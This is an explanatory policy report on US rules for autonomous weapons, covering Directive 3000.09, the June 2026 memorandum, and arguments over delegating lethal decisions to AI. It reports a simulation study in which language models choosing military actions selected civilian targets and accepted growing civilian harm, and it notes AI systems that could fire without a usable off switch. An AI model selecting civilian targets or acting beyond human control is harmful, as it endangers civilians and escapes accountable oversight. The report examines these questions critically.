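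No one outside the government knows how strict the reviewers are. CSIS described the process as "incredibly rigorous" before the 2023 reissue. But Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the process, seven years after the department created it. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Reporters asked again that autumn and got no answer, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The prospect of review may have discouraged the services from proposing such weapons, or any approvals may be secret.

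### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that also target only equipment
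- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some forms of jamming

These weapons must still meet the human-judgement standard and pass testing and legal review. The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is the loosest of those that allow a weapon to fire by itself, because it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. If the department fields thousands of drones, this exemption could apply to a growing number of guns and interceptors.

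A service normally makes the first judgement about whether its weapon is exempt from review. A working group with members from across the department will advise if asked, and the department's buying rules are meant to ensure that the service documents its conclusion. But Human Rights Watch found it unclear in 2023 who is responsible for deciding whether a weapon needs review. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

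The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a weapon in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers, and almost any war could be used to justify one. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the human-judgement standard, the testing rules and the law of war still apply.

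### Testing, boundaries and ways to stop

The testing rules cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers must examine the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for behaviour the designers did not anticipate. The directive has a few testing rules specific to AI, although NOTUS reports that it has none. Testers must verify that the AI in a weapon is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Later software changes require new tests to check that critical safety features have not been weakened.

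Testing should give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and the Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It sets no pass mark, so officials decide what is acceptable. They may have fewer people to help them assess weapons, because the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

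Every weapon the directive covers must keep to limits of time and area, like those in the air-base example. If a weapon cannot keep to them while an enemy is jamming its radio link, it cannot get input from an operator, so it must be able to end the attack by itself. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so an hour over a patch of desert and a week over a whole province could both comply if a commander intended those limits and the weapon could keep to them.

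Operators need clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, so other autonomous weapons could have an off switch that nobody can use in time.

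### Where the directive runs out

The directive's limits depend on a weapon's category. Noah Tan's example in Just Security of the scattered tank formation shows how that category can change in flight. The drones are semi-autonomous at launch because an operator has selected a particular formation. Once they hunt for the scattered tanks one by one, software may be selecting the targets instead of the operator.

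Scouts saw the formation 20 minutes before the launch. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in that time, so when the swarm takes off, each tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That area may also contain tanks from other units, farm vehicles, or crews who are trying to surrender. The department treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous provided that crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to find only the selected targets. That condition is much easier to meet with a missile that flies for one minute than with a swarm that searches an area this size.

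If the operator's original choice still counts, the swarm needs no senior review. If it doesn't, the swarm is selecting its own targets, and senior officials should have approved it before development and again before fielding. Tan adds that it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible if the drones then broke the law of war. A boundary on the map would satisfy the rule on area but would not identify the tanks. Tan wants the department to state how tightly bounded a target group must be. The department could also make the operator's selection lapse once the drones lose the formation, but the enemy could then stop the attack by jamming them.

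A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to AI agents or planning software. It also excludes mines and cyber capabilities. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz justifies excluding cyber systems on the grounds that other policies govern them.

Suppose an AI agent can send targets to a missile battery. If the agent picks a target and the missile launches without anyone choosing that target, the directive probably applies. It defines an operator as a person, so no operator has selected the target and the missile no longer counts as semi-autonomous. But if an officer has five seconds to click "approve", the arrangement is arguably semi-autonomous again and needs no senior review, even though the agent has done the same work. The directive therefore covers full automation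 better than it covers human approval that has become a formality.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after Trump ordered the directive's revision, proposes that software count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The testing rules would then cover the software whether or not an officer approved the strike. The department would have to decide which software counts, since an ordinary digital map also influences which targets people choose.

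### The June 2026 memorandum

The revision could close these gaps or widen them. Trump ordered it on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. He gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and required a review every year after that. Commentators have wrongly described the order as a 90-day review of the directive.

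The memorandum gives few details about what the update should include. The update must account for rapid changes in AI and ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but he also requires AI to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. Hegseth had already shown a preference for fewer restrictions in January, when he ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

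The memorandum does not reserve lethal decisions for people. It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a human on the loop. It also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a program presumably cannot hold a commander's authority, but a commander could delegate particular actions to it. The paragraph that makes commanders accountable covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention the choice of targets.

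Trump also revoked President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance". A federal committee on national security systems and the White House budget office were to issue a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days. A classified annex was due in the same period. The annex may contain further limits on military AI, but the public cannot check whether it does.

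Gallego fears that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Horowitz told NOTUS that he is less concerned because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. His trust is reasonable, since troops have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but reliability does not settle how much a person should decide. A drone that reliably hits whatever its software identifies as an army truck could still destroy one carrying wounded soldiers.

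No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. Officials may have finished a new one without publishing it. The law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days but does not require a public announcement. The department cleared the 2023 version for public release, so keeping a new one secret would be a departure.

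### Assurances, nuclear weapons and China

The limits officials promise in speech are often stricter than those the department has put in writing. Hegseth has testified that humans make lethal decisions, and Trump spoke about such decisions in an interview with *Time* in April 2026. The official who spoke to NOTUS promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" but did not define them. None of these statements changed the directive.

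Hegseth's statement, if read as a rule, would exclude autonomous weapons that choose which people to kill, but the directive allows those weapons if senior officials approve. The statement may instead describe only current practice, which could change next year without anyone breaking a rule. Testimony deserves more weight than an interview because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but a later change of policy would not make honest testimony a lie. Hegseth could make the assurance an internal rule by adding one sentence to the overdue update.

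The firmest written commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise therefore covers important steps in preparing the information a president relies on, as well as the launch itself. Because it is policy, a later administration can replace it.

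The guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum repeated the nuclear rule. Trump revoked the memorandum in June, which presumably cancelled that version of the rule, but he did not mention the posture review. The revocation leaves the rule with less written support, but it is not evidence that anyone plans to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A categorical ban was still only a proposal in July, when Liang reported on a Senate committee's draft. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but would not ban its use in nuclear targeting.

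The most recent assurance is the least documented. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, Voice of America reported that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control".

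Being "involved" could mean approving each strike or only switching a system on. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments recorded this in their written accounts. The 2026 understanding has no agreed text, so neither government could easily show that the other had broken it.

### From statute to remark

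Only a law can set a limit that neither a president nor a defense secretary can cancel alone. So far, Congress has used that power mainly to obtain information about autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and explain them. The 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability.

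The table ranks the stated limits by formal authority, strongest first. The law of war applies separately, regardless of department policy.

| Limit | What it requires or promises | Who can change it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | Notice to Congress of waivers and changes to the directive, and annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons | Congress, through a new law | The Defense Department |
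| Memorandum of 5 June 2026 | Controllable AI, and an updated directive with annual reviews | The President | Federal agencies, but it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court |
| Directive 3000.09 | Design for human judgement, testing, and senior review of some weapons | The defense secretary or deputy secretary | The whole department, though the deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
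| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for critical steps in nuclear decisions | The current administration | Officials, as long as it remains policy |
| Revised targeting doctrine | A warning against over-reliance on AI without human oversight | The Joint Staff | Nobody strictly, because commanders may depart from it |
| Hegseth's testimony | Humans make lethal decisions | Hegseth or a successor | Nobody, as a rule for future conduct |
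| US account of the Trump–Xi understanding | Humans are always involved in military decisions made with AI | Either government | Nobody, without an agreed text |
| Remarks to the press, including Trump's to *Time* | Assurances about human decisions | The speaker | Nobody |

The directive has more everyday effect than its formal rank suggests. It sits below the statutes and the presidential memorandum, but it is the only one of the three that requires officials to approve a particular autonomous weapon before a unit takes it into combat.

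## The case for delegating some decisions to AI

At a symposium his office organised in February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked whether a human would always be in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington Times, 2024). He also promised that there would always be "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and takes responsibility for deploying it.

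Martell's remarks contain both of the main arguments for delegation. The argument from necessity is that people are sometimes too slow, too few or out of contact, so either a machine decides or nobody does. The argument from advance judgement is that people can exercise control beforehand, through design, testing, rules of engagement and the choice to activate a weapon, so they can keep control without approving each shot. The first argument justifies delegation only when people can't make the decision themselves, while the second, if it is right, could justify delegation even when an operator has plenty of time to approve a shot.

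### Attacks too fast for people

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that people may be too slow to make some military decisions. His example is Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put weapons in space. In his scenario, China launches a hypersonic missile and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. At five times the speed of sound, the missile would travel roughly 150 kilometres in that time. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said in an early 2026 podcast that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that it is impractical to station people in orbit to find and shoot the missile. AI might also have to distinguish a decoy from a warhead and choose a weapon to suit the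 trajectory.

A mass attack creates a different problem, because an interceptor fired at one target cannot be used on the next. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the network's security analyst Aaron McLean cites Israel's missile defences. He argues that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive over a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept, with what and when. If 300 arrived over three hours, they would be 36 seconds apart on average, but an attacker would send many of them together.

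This is the strongest part of the case for delegation, and some of the technology is already in use. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that Ukraine has more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv, which fire clouds of shrapnel at jet-powered drones on their final approach.

But the argument does not extend to attacks in general. Michael considers automatic missile defence low risk because it happens in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". Neither reason applies when the target is a truck on a road or a person. Michael says that Anthropic, the AI company whose limits on military use he opposed, offered exceptions for his missile and drone-swarm examples. He refused them because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account,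 but even as he tells it, the examples justify a narrower permission than the one he wanted.

Forces can attack quickly without delegating the final decision. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that US forces fighting Iran could prepare their next strike in under four hours with a human still in the loop. That pace may still be too fast for people to review targets properly.

Speed carries risks in a crisis between nuclear powers. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, accepts that analysts tire and commanders become overloaded while software keeps working. But she imagines an AI system detecting unusual fleet movements near a contested strait. It moves missile defences and prepares options for a counterstrike, and within minutes political leaders must respond to a threat that nobody has confirmed. They risk losing an advantage if they wait and starting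 a war by mistake if they act. Watson concludes that "speed must be governed". A system that improves a ship's defence could therefore make a wider war more likely if it also shortens the time leaders have to think.

### When jamming cuts the link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that carries video to a pilot and commands back to the drone. If a jammer blocks that signal, the drone usually misses unless it can finish the attack by itself. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, calls this last-mile autonomy an "absolute necessity" for armies facing heavy jamming (Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, podcast interview).

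Ukraine's experience supports him. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) describes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a drone team until early 2025 and left somewhat disillusioned, partly because jamming so often threw drones off course. That year Ukraine began large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range drones. In 2026 it added AI guidance to longer-range "middle-strike" drones, which since the spring have relentlessly attacked Russian convoys in a supply zone about 150 miles deep.

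Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone built largely of foam and plywood, needs little AI to continue an attack without its operator. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the operator first picks a target and locks on to it. Software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course, so the attack continues even if the link to the operator fails. The software does not classify the object, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025.

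Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target. Under the US directive, a weapon that only finishes such an attack would be semi-autonomous. In June 2026, Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that Ukrainian operators still fly drones manually until the final approach, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Ukraine's defence ministry bans fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026).

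Russia's V2U drone is probably fully autonomous, according to Bondar. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but Bondar reports that those it recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of contact. An operator therefore could not confirm or stop an attack, and there was no signal to jam. Bondar infers the drone's autonomy from these missing parts, its onboard AI computer and its behaviour. Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

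The V2U also shows a limit of the argument from jamming. A person on the loop needs a working link to veto an action, just as a person in the loop needs one to approve it, so jamming that prevents approval usually prevents a veto too. The argument therefore cannot justify the arrangement in the Pentagon's revised doctrine, in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, unless the monitoring ends before the link is lost.

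Fibre-optic cables are another answer to jamming. They carry signals that a radio jammer can't reach, but they add weight, reduce range and can be cut. Autonomy also gives the enemy something new to attack. ARI warns that opponents can corrupt a system's training data or show its sensors deceptive inputs. Such deception could make a drone hit the wrong target, whereas jamming usually makes it miss.

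### More drones than pilots

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. If each needs a skilled pilot throughout its flight, the number of pilots limits how many an army can use. The shortage is especially serious for Ukraine because Russia has many more soldiers. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that experts expected faster computing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, particularly if armies used swarms, although officials insisted humans would always be in control.

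So far, Ukraine has saved labour mainly by automating flight and the final approach, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Better guidance can also reduce the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Neither saving requires software to decide what to attack. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely.

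A shortage of operators is a good reason to let drones fly themselves, but it is a reason to let them make attack decisions mainly when many must strike together. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones that each fly themselves for half an hour, and needs 30 seconds to check each target. The checks take ten minutes, so one person can approve every attack if the drones arrive at different times. If they all arrive at once, the last has to wait more than nine minutes. The commander can assign more people to check targets or stagger the attack, but a staggered attack is easier to defend against.

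Such attacks remain rare, if they happen at all. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had fielded the coordinated swarms its drone maker Kronshtadt had advertised since 2021, and Ukrainian soldiers she interviewed couldn't confirm any. The closest example may be the V2U, which uses visual markings to fly in groups. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, in civilian as well as military work, which doesn't suggest that it expects machines to replace operators soon.

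### The fear that rivals will delegate first

One argument for delegation is that the United States must prepare for it in case its enemies delegate too. If an enemy's weapons fire without waiting for approval, a force that waits could plausibly lose before its officers respond. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the point at which war outpaces human thinking a "battlefield singularity". In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, he warns that competition might push people out of the loop, but he expects the shift to take decades.

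Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, but the article cites no evidence that such a weapon is in service.

The evidence is strongest for Russia because of the V2U drone. But Russian manufacturers' claims about other drones have not held up well, and such claims are poor evidence of what an army has fielded. The manufacturer of the Lancet attack drone has advertised increasingly capable AI guidance, yet Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one strike on a naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering. Kronshtadt promoted its Orion drone as increasingly autonomous, but Ukrainian specialists found that captured Orions lacked the advanced computers this would normally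 require.

Watson describes a Chinese military doctrine that focuses more on using AI in command, information processing and planning than on autonomous weapons. This could still give China a speed advantage, but better decision support might be the appropriate response. Bajak notes that China, Russia and Iran had not signed a US-initiated pledge on responsible military AI as of November 2023. This makes their intentions harder to trust but does not show what they have built.

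The best-known claim that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers concerns Ukraine, which the United States has armed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no link to an operator. He said people later flew other drones to the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. UNITED24 Media reported in August that his statements are the only evidence. CSIS had concluded in 2025, after dozens of interviews, that autonomous weapons were not yet present in the war. CSIS might have missed a single secret test, but there is too little evidence for the claim to show that Ukraine fights this way. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step.

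A later Small Wars Journal article argues that disputed claims can shape doctrine and weapons purchases, and that states may adapt to the mere possibility of autonomous weapons in combat. If each government treats rumours about the others as proof, all of them could delegate decisions to AI out of fear that another already has.

Competition with China is a clearer reason to adopt AI than to delegate the use of force to it. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argue that the contest depends on which military puts AI into wide use. Their examples are contracting, maintenance and software for operations centres, and they count human oversight among the Pentagon's existing safeguards. CNAS (2026) wants the United States to adopt AI faster while keeping it under human control. Steckler warns that carelessly handing over lethal decisions could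 endanger soldiers and make the military less willing to use AI at all.

### Judgement before the shot

The argument from advance judgement does not depend on any of these situations. Horowitz starts with the "fire and forget" missile. When a pilot launches one at an enemy radar, no one supervises it afterwards, but few people would deny that a human decided to use force.

The argument then has three steps. First, the law requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, whatever weapon they use. Second, commanders can make those judgements before activating a weapon if they know how it behaves and what it is likely to encounter. Third, a later approval adds control only if the person giving it has useful information and enough time. Deptula, the retired Air Force general, similarly told Task & Purpose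 that the standard that matters is "appropriate human judgment", which he did not equate with approving each shot.

A commander might send a drone to hunt tanks in a valley after confirming that civilians have left and limiting the search to one hour. Testers would already have measured how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for tanks. These precautions may protect civilians better than an operator with four seconds to approve a blurred image. Annett extends this idea to decision-support software, arguing that people should build legal and ethical limits into a system's objectives, displays and thresholds for escalation instead of concentrating authority at one point.

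The weakness is that circumstances change after the decision. Horowitz himself says the enemy radar might be on top of a school or hospital. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, gives the example of a landmine, which cannot tell friend from foe once laid and is difficult to control or recall. The soldiers who laid it may have judged very well who was likely to cross the field that week, but the mine can still explode under a farmer years later. In the valley, a family might return after 40 minutes to collect its belongings.

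The case for relying on human judgement made in advance is most convincing when the weapon operates briefly, in a small and predictable area, against objects that are easy to identify. The argument therefore depends on limiting how long the weapon can search and how large an area it can cover, but Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum for either.

Horowitz also sets conditions that broader calls for delegation tend to leave out. He told Schneider that he was assuming the Pentagon would obey the law and its own rules, and that a new weapon should perform at least as well as existing ones. He agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready to power autonomous weapons, and thought it was hard to work out how to test them for that. He is therefore defending the use of particular weapons that the military has tested, not a general transfer of military judgement to AI.

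### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Advocates of delegation also compare machines with the people they would replace. Schneider asked Horowitz about drones that outperform a sleep-deprived human. Horowitz replied that a system that hits a specific target more effectively than an exhausted 18-year-old "seems like a better weapon system", provided that people remain responsible for it.

Fatigue is a problem, but it does not automatically favour delegation. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos argues for human judgement, even though his essay opens 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Software can also help a tired soldier notice a mistake without taking over the decision to fire. Although programs do not get angry, an angry officer can still give them criteria that are much too broad.

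The claim that machines are more accurate requires evidence that they identify targets correctly, and most published figures measure something else. CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate at which Ukrainian drones successfully engaged targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Much of that improvement came from overcoming jamming and reducing the need for a skilled pilot. The figures measure how often a drone reached a target, whether or not it was the right one. The aim was also imprecise, since Ukrainian forces expected hits within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point.

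UNITED24 Media, which is backed by the Ukrainian government, reports that AI-assisted interceptor drones succeed up to 95 per cent of the time. This is evidence for automated air defence, but the figure is a best case. It also concerns attacks on other drones, so it is little evidence of how well software can tell a soldier from a farmer.

CSIS also reports that software has extended the typical range at which drones recognise targets in combat from 300 metres to one kilometre, and to two kilometres in good conditions. A longer range gives a drone or its operator more time, but it does not measure how often the software makes mistakes. According to CSIS, the software can identify decoys and camouflage that fool people, but it still has difficulty with camouflaged and fast-moving targets and in bad weather. Developers have to keep updating it with new images as the enemy changes its methods.

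There appears to be no recent public figure for how accurately Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, identifies targets. Engineers have changed the software substantially since the older figures were published, so those figures can't be used to judge whether the current system is more or less accurate than an analyst. Plumb and Horowitz say that the Pentagon's validated AI tools are accurate enough to save lives, but they give no numbers. Both have held senior Pentagon posts and may have seen convincing tests, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

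Even a low error rate could be dangerous when most of the objects a weapon detects are civilian. Suppose software scans 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. It correctly flags 95 per cent of the military trucks and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilian trucks. On average it flags 9.5 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its proposed targets are civilian. The same error rates would matter far less in an empty desert, or against missiles diving at a ship, where almost everything the sensor detects is a threat.

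## The case for keeping a person in each decision to use force

In the example of the flagged trucks, a person who looked at each of the 19 or 20 vehicles could probably spare most of the civilian ones. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Opponents of delegation share this reasoning, but some would not require a person to approve every strike.

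### Three different demands

Some governments and campaign groups want a treaty banning weapons that target people without human control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that Austria proposed a ban in 2018 on autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control.

Others want human control to be a binding duty. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in 2018 that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans". DiNapoli, a US Army major and military lawyer, wants the Pentagon to write meaningful human control into its targeting policy.

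Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said at a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he said people must first have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (SecurityWeek, *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*). His concern is narrower than the belief that a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is, because good enough test results could resolve it.

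### What meaningful human control would require

The campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into diplomatic use in 2014, but governments have not agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposed definitions and adds a fifth.

| Proposal | What people need | Must someone be able to step in during the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, and time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm | Yes, with a rapid way to stop it |
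| CNAS, 2015 | Enough information for a conscious and lawful decision, plus training and a tested weapon | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information and accountability | Yes |
| Red Cross, 2017 | Predictability, an understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, and limits on tasks, targets, time and area | Yes |
| DiNapoli, 2026 | The ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes | Not always |

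The difference in the last column matters most in practice, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot meet a rule that a person must be able to intervene. DiNapoli rejects that rule as too narrow and inconsistent with weapons that states already use.

In his view, people can control a system when they design and test it, when they operate it and when they oversee it. Less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead in a park because he has taught the child to stop at the road, but who may need to take a neighbour's child by the hand. DiNapoli applies the same reasoning to C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. He argues that people control it even in its fully automatic mode, through the criteria they programmed and tested.

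DiNapoli's standard therefore does not guarantee a person in each decision, and it has much in common with the argument from advance judgement. He believes the Pentagon already follows the standard in practice, although US diplomats have repeatedly rejected the term. The Red Cross is less sure that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control once a weapon is choosing its own targets.

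The proposal would change more for software than for weapons. At a 2020 Army demonstration, a ground station called TITAN compiled sensor data, a program called Prometheus turned the data into target coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover any of these systems, but DiNapoli's standard would cover all three.

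Critics object that human control is impossible because machines process more data than any person can check. DiNapoli answers that a conductor does not have to play every instrument. The comparison is limited, since a conductor can hear a wrong note, while an officer looking at a list of coordinates may have no sign that one is wrong.

Other critics consider the term "meaningful human control" too vague to enforce. Its defenders reply that the law of war already relies on flexible phrases such as "all feasible precautions", which states clarify through practice. This is a fair defence of a general standard, but it weakens the claim that "meaningful human control" is much stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two are hard to tell apart under DiNapoli's definition.

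A third objection is that the United States would lose its advantage if it waited for people to approve decisions. DiNapoli replies that the same reasoning would rule out any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. There is also some evidence that human approval need not reduce efficiency much. SecurityWeek cites a Georgetown University case study in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best recent US unit, with 2,000 fewer people. Helen Toner, who leads the centre that published the study, said that people still make the crucial decisions.

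### Can software apply the law of war?

The legal argument rests on distinction (telling military targets from civilians), proportionality (weighing civilian harm against military advantage) and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians).

All three depend on context. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter trying to surrender. A program can estimate how many people are near a bridge, but the value of destroying it depends on whether the enemy needs it tonight and what the commander plans to do tomorrow. The law has no formula for weighing that value against a civilian life. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that the law therefore requires people to deliberate, not just to reach a particular result.

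One experiment gives the argument some support. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions, with language models choosing the military actions. All three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, selected civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, with the average simulated civilian casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

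These were general-purpose models that are now old and that no military had adapted for targeting, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted systems would behave. The study also compared models only with one another, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. But it is good evidence against assuming that a model will comply with the law of war because its training data included that law. The nearly fourfold difference between models means that the choice of supplier may affect how many civilians die.

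Supporters of delegation answer that the law regulates the effects of attacks and the conduct of people, whatever mechanism they use. The US government took a similar position in a 2024 submission to the United Nations, which described the key issue as ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, a commander breaks the law by sending a drone that cannot recognise civilians into a market, but may be acting lawfully in sending the same drone against ships in an empty sea.

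This answer defeats the claim that every autonomous weapon is illegal, but it does not help much in a town, where the commander would need good evidence that the drone can tell a fighter from a shopkeeper. DiNapoli, who otherwise favours control, expects that AI could eventually outperform people at important parts of distinction and proportionality, since it can consider more factors and does not get tired. He cites AI that diagnoses illnesses and predicts emotions. But a fighter hiding among civilians is trying to deceive the system, which patients do not usually do to their doctors. DiNapoli also points out that if the law already ruled out these weapons, nobody would need a new treaty to ban them.

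### A machine's decision to kill

The moral argument would still apply if machines followed the law perfectly. Asaro asks whether a machine ought to make life-and-death decisions "at all". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Pope Leo XIV described AI in 2025 as "above all else a tool" (quoted by DiNapoli), and argued in 2026 that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

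DiNapoli argues that someone on one side of a war must be able to recognise the humanity of the people on the other. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a crowded city. The fighters turn into a quieter street, one block from a clearing with no civilians. The drone fires before they reach the clearing, killing them and several people nearby. The strike is legal in DiNapoli's example because the civilian deaths are not excessive and the drone waited for the crowd to thin, but a person might have waited until the fighters reached the clearing.

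A programmer could solve this case by programming the drone to wait whenever a short delay would save lives and the target could not escape, but only if someone had thought of the situation beforehand. Mercy is useful partly because a person can show it in situations that no one planned for.

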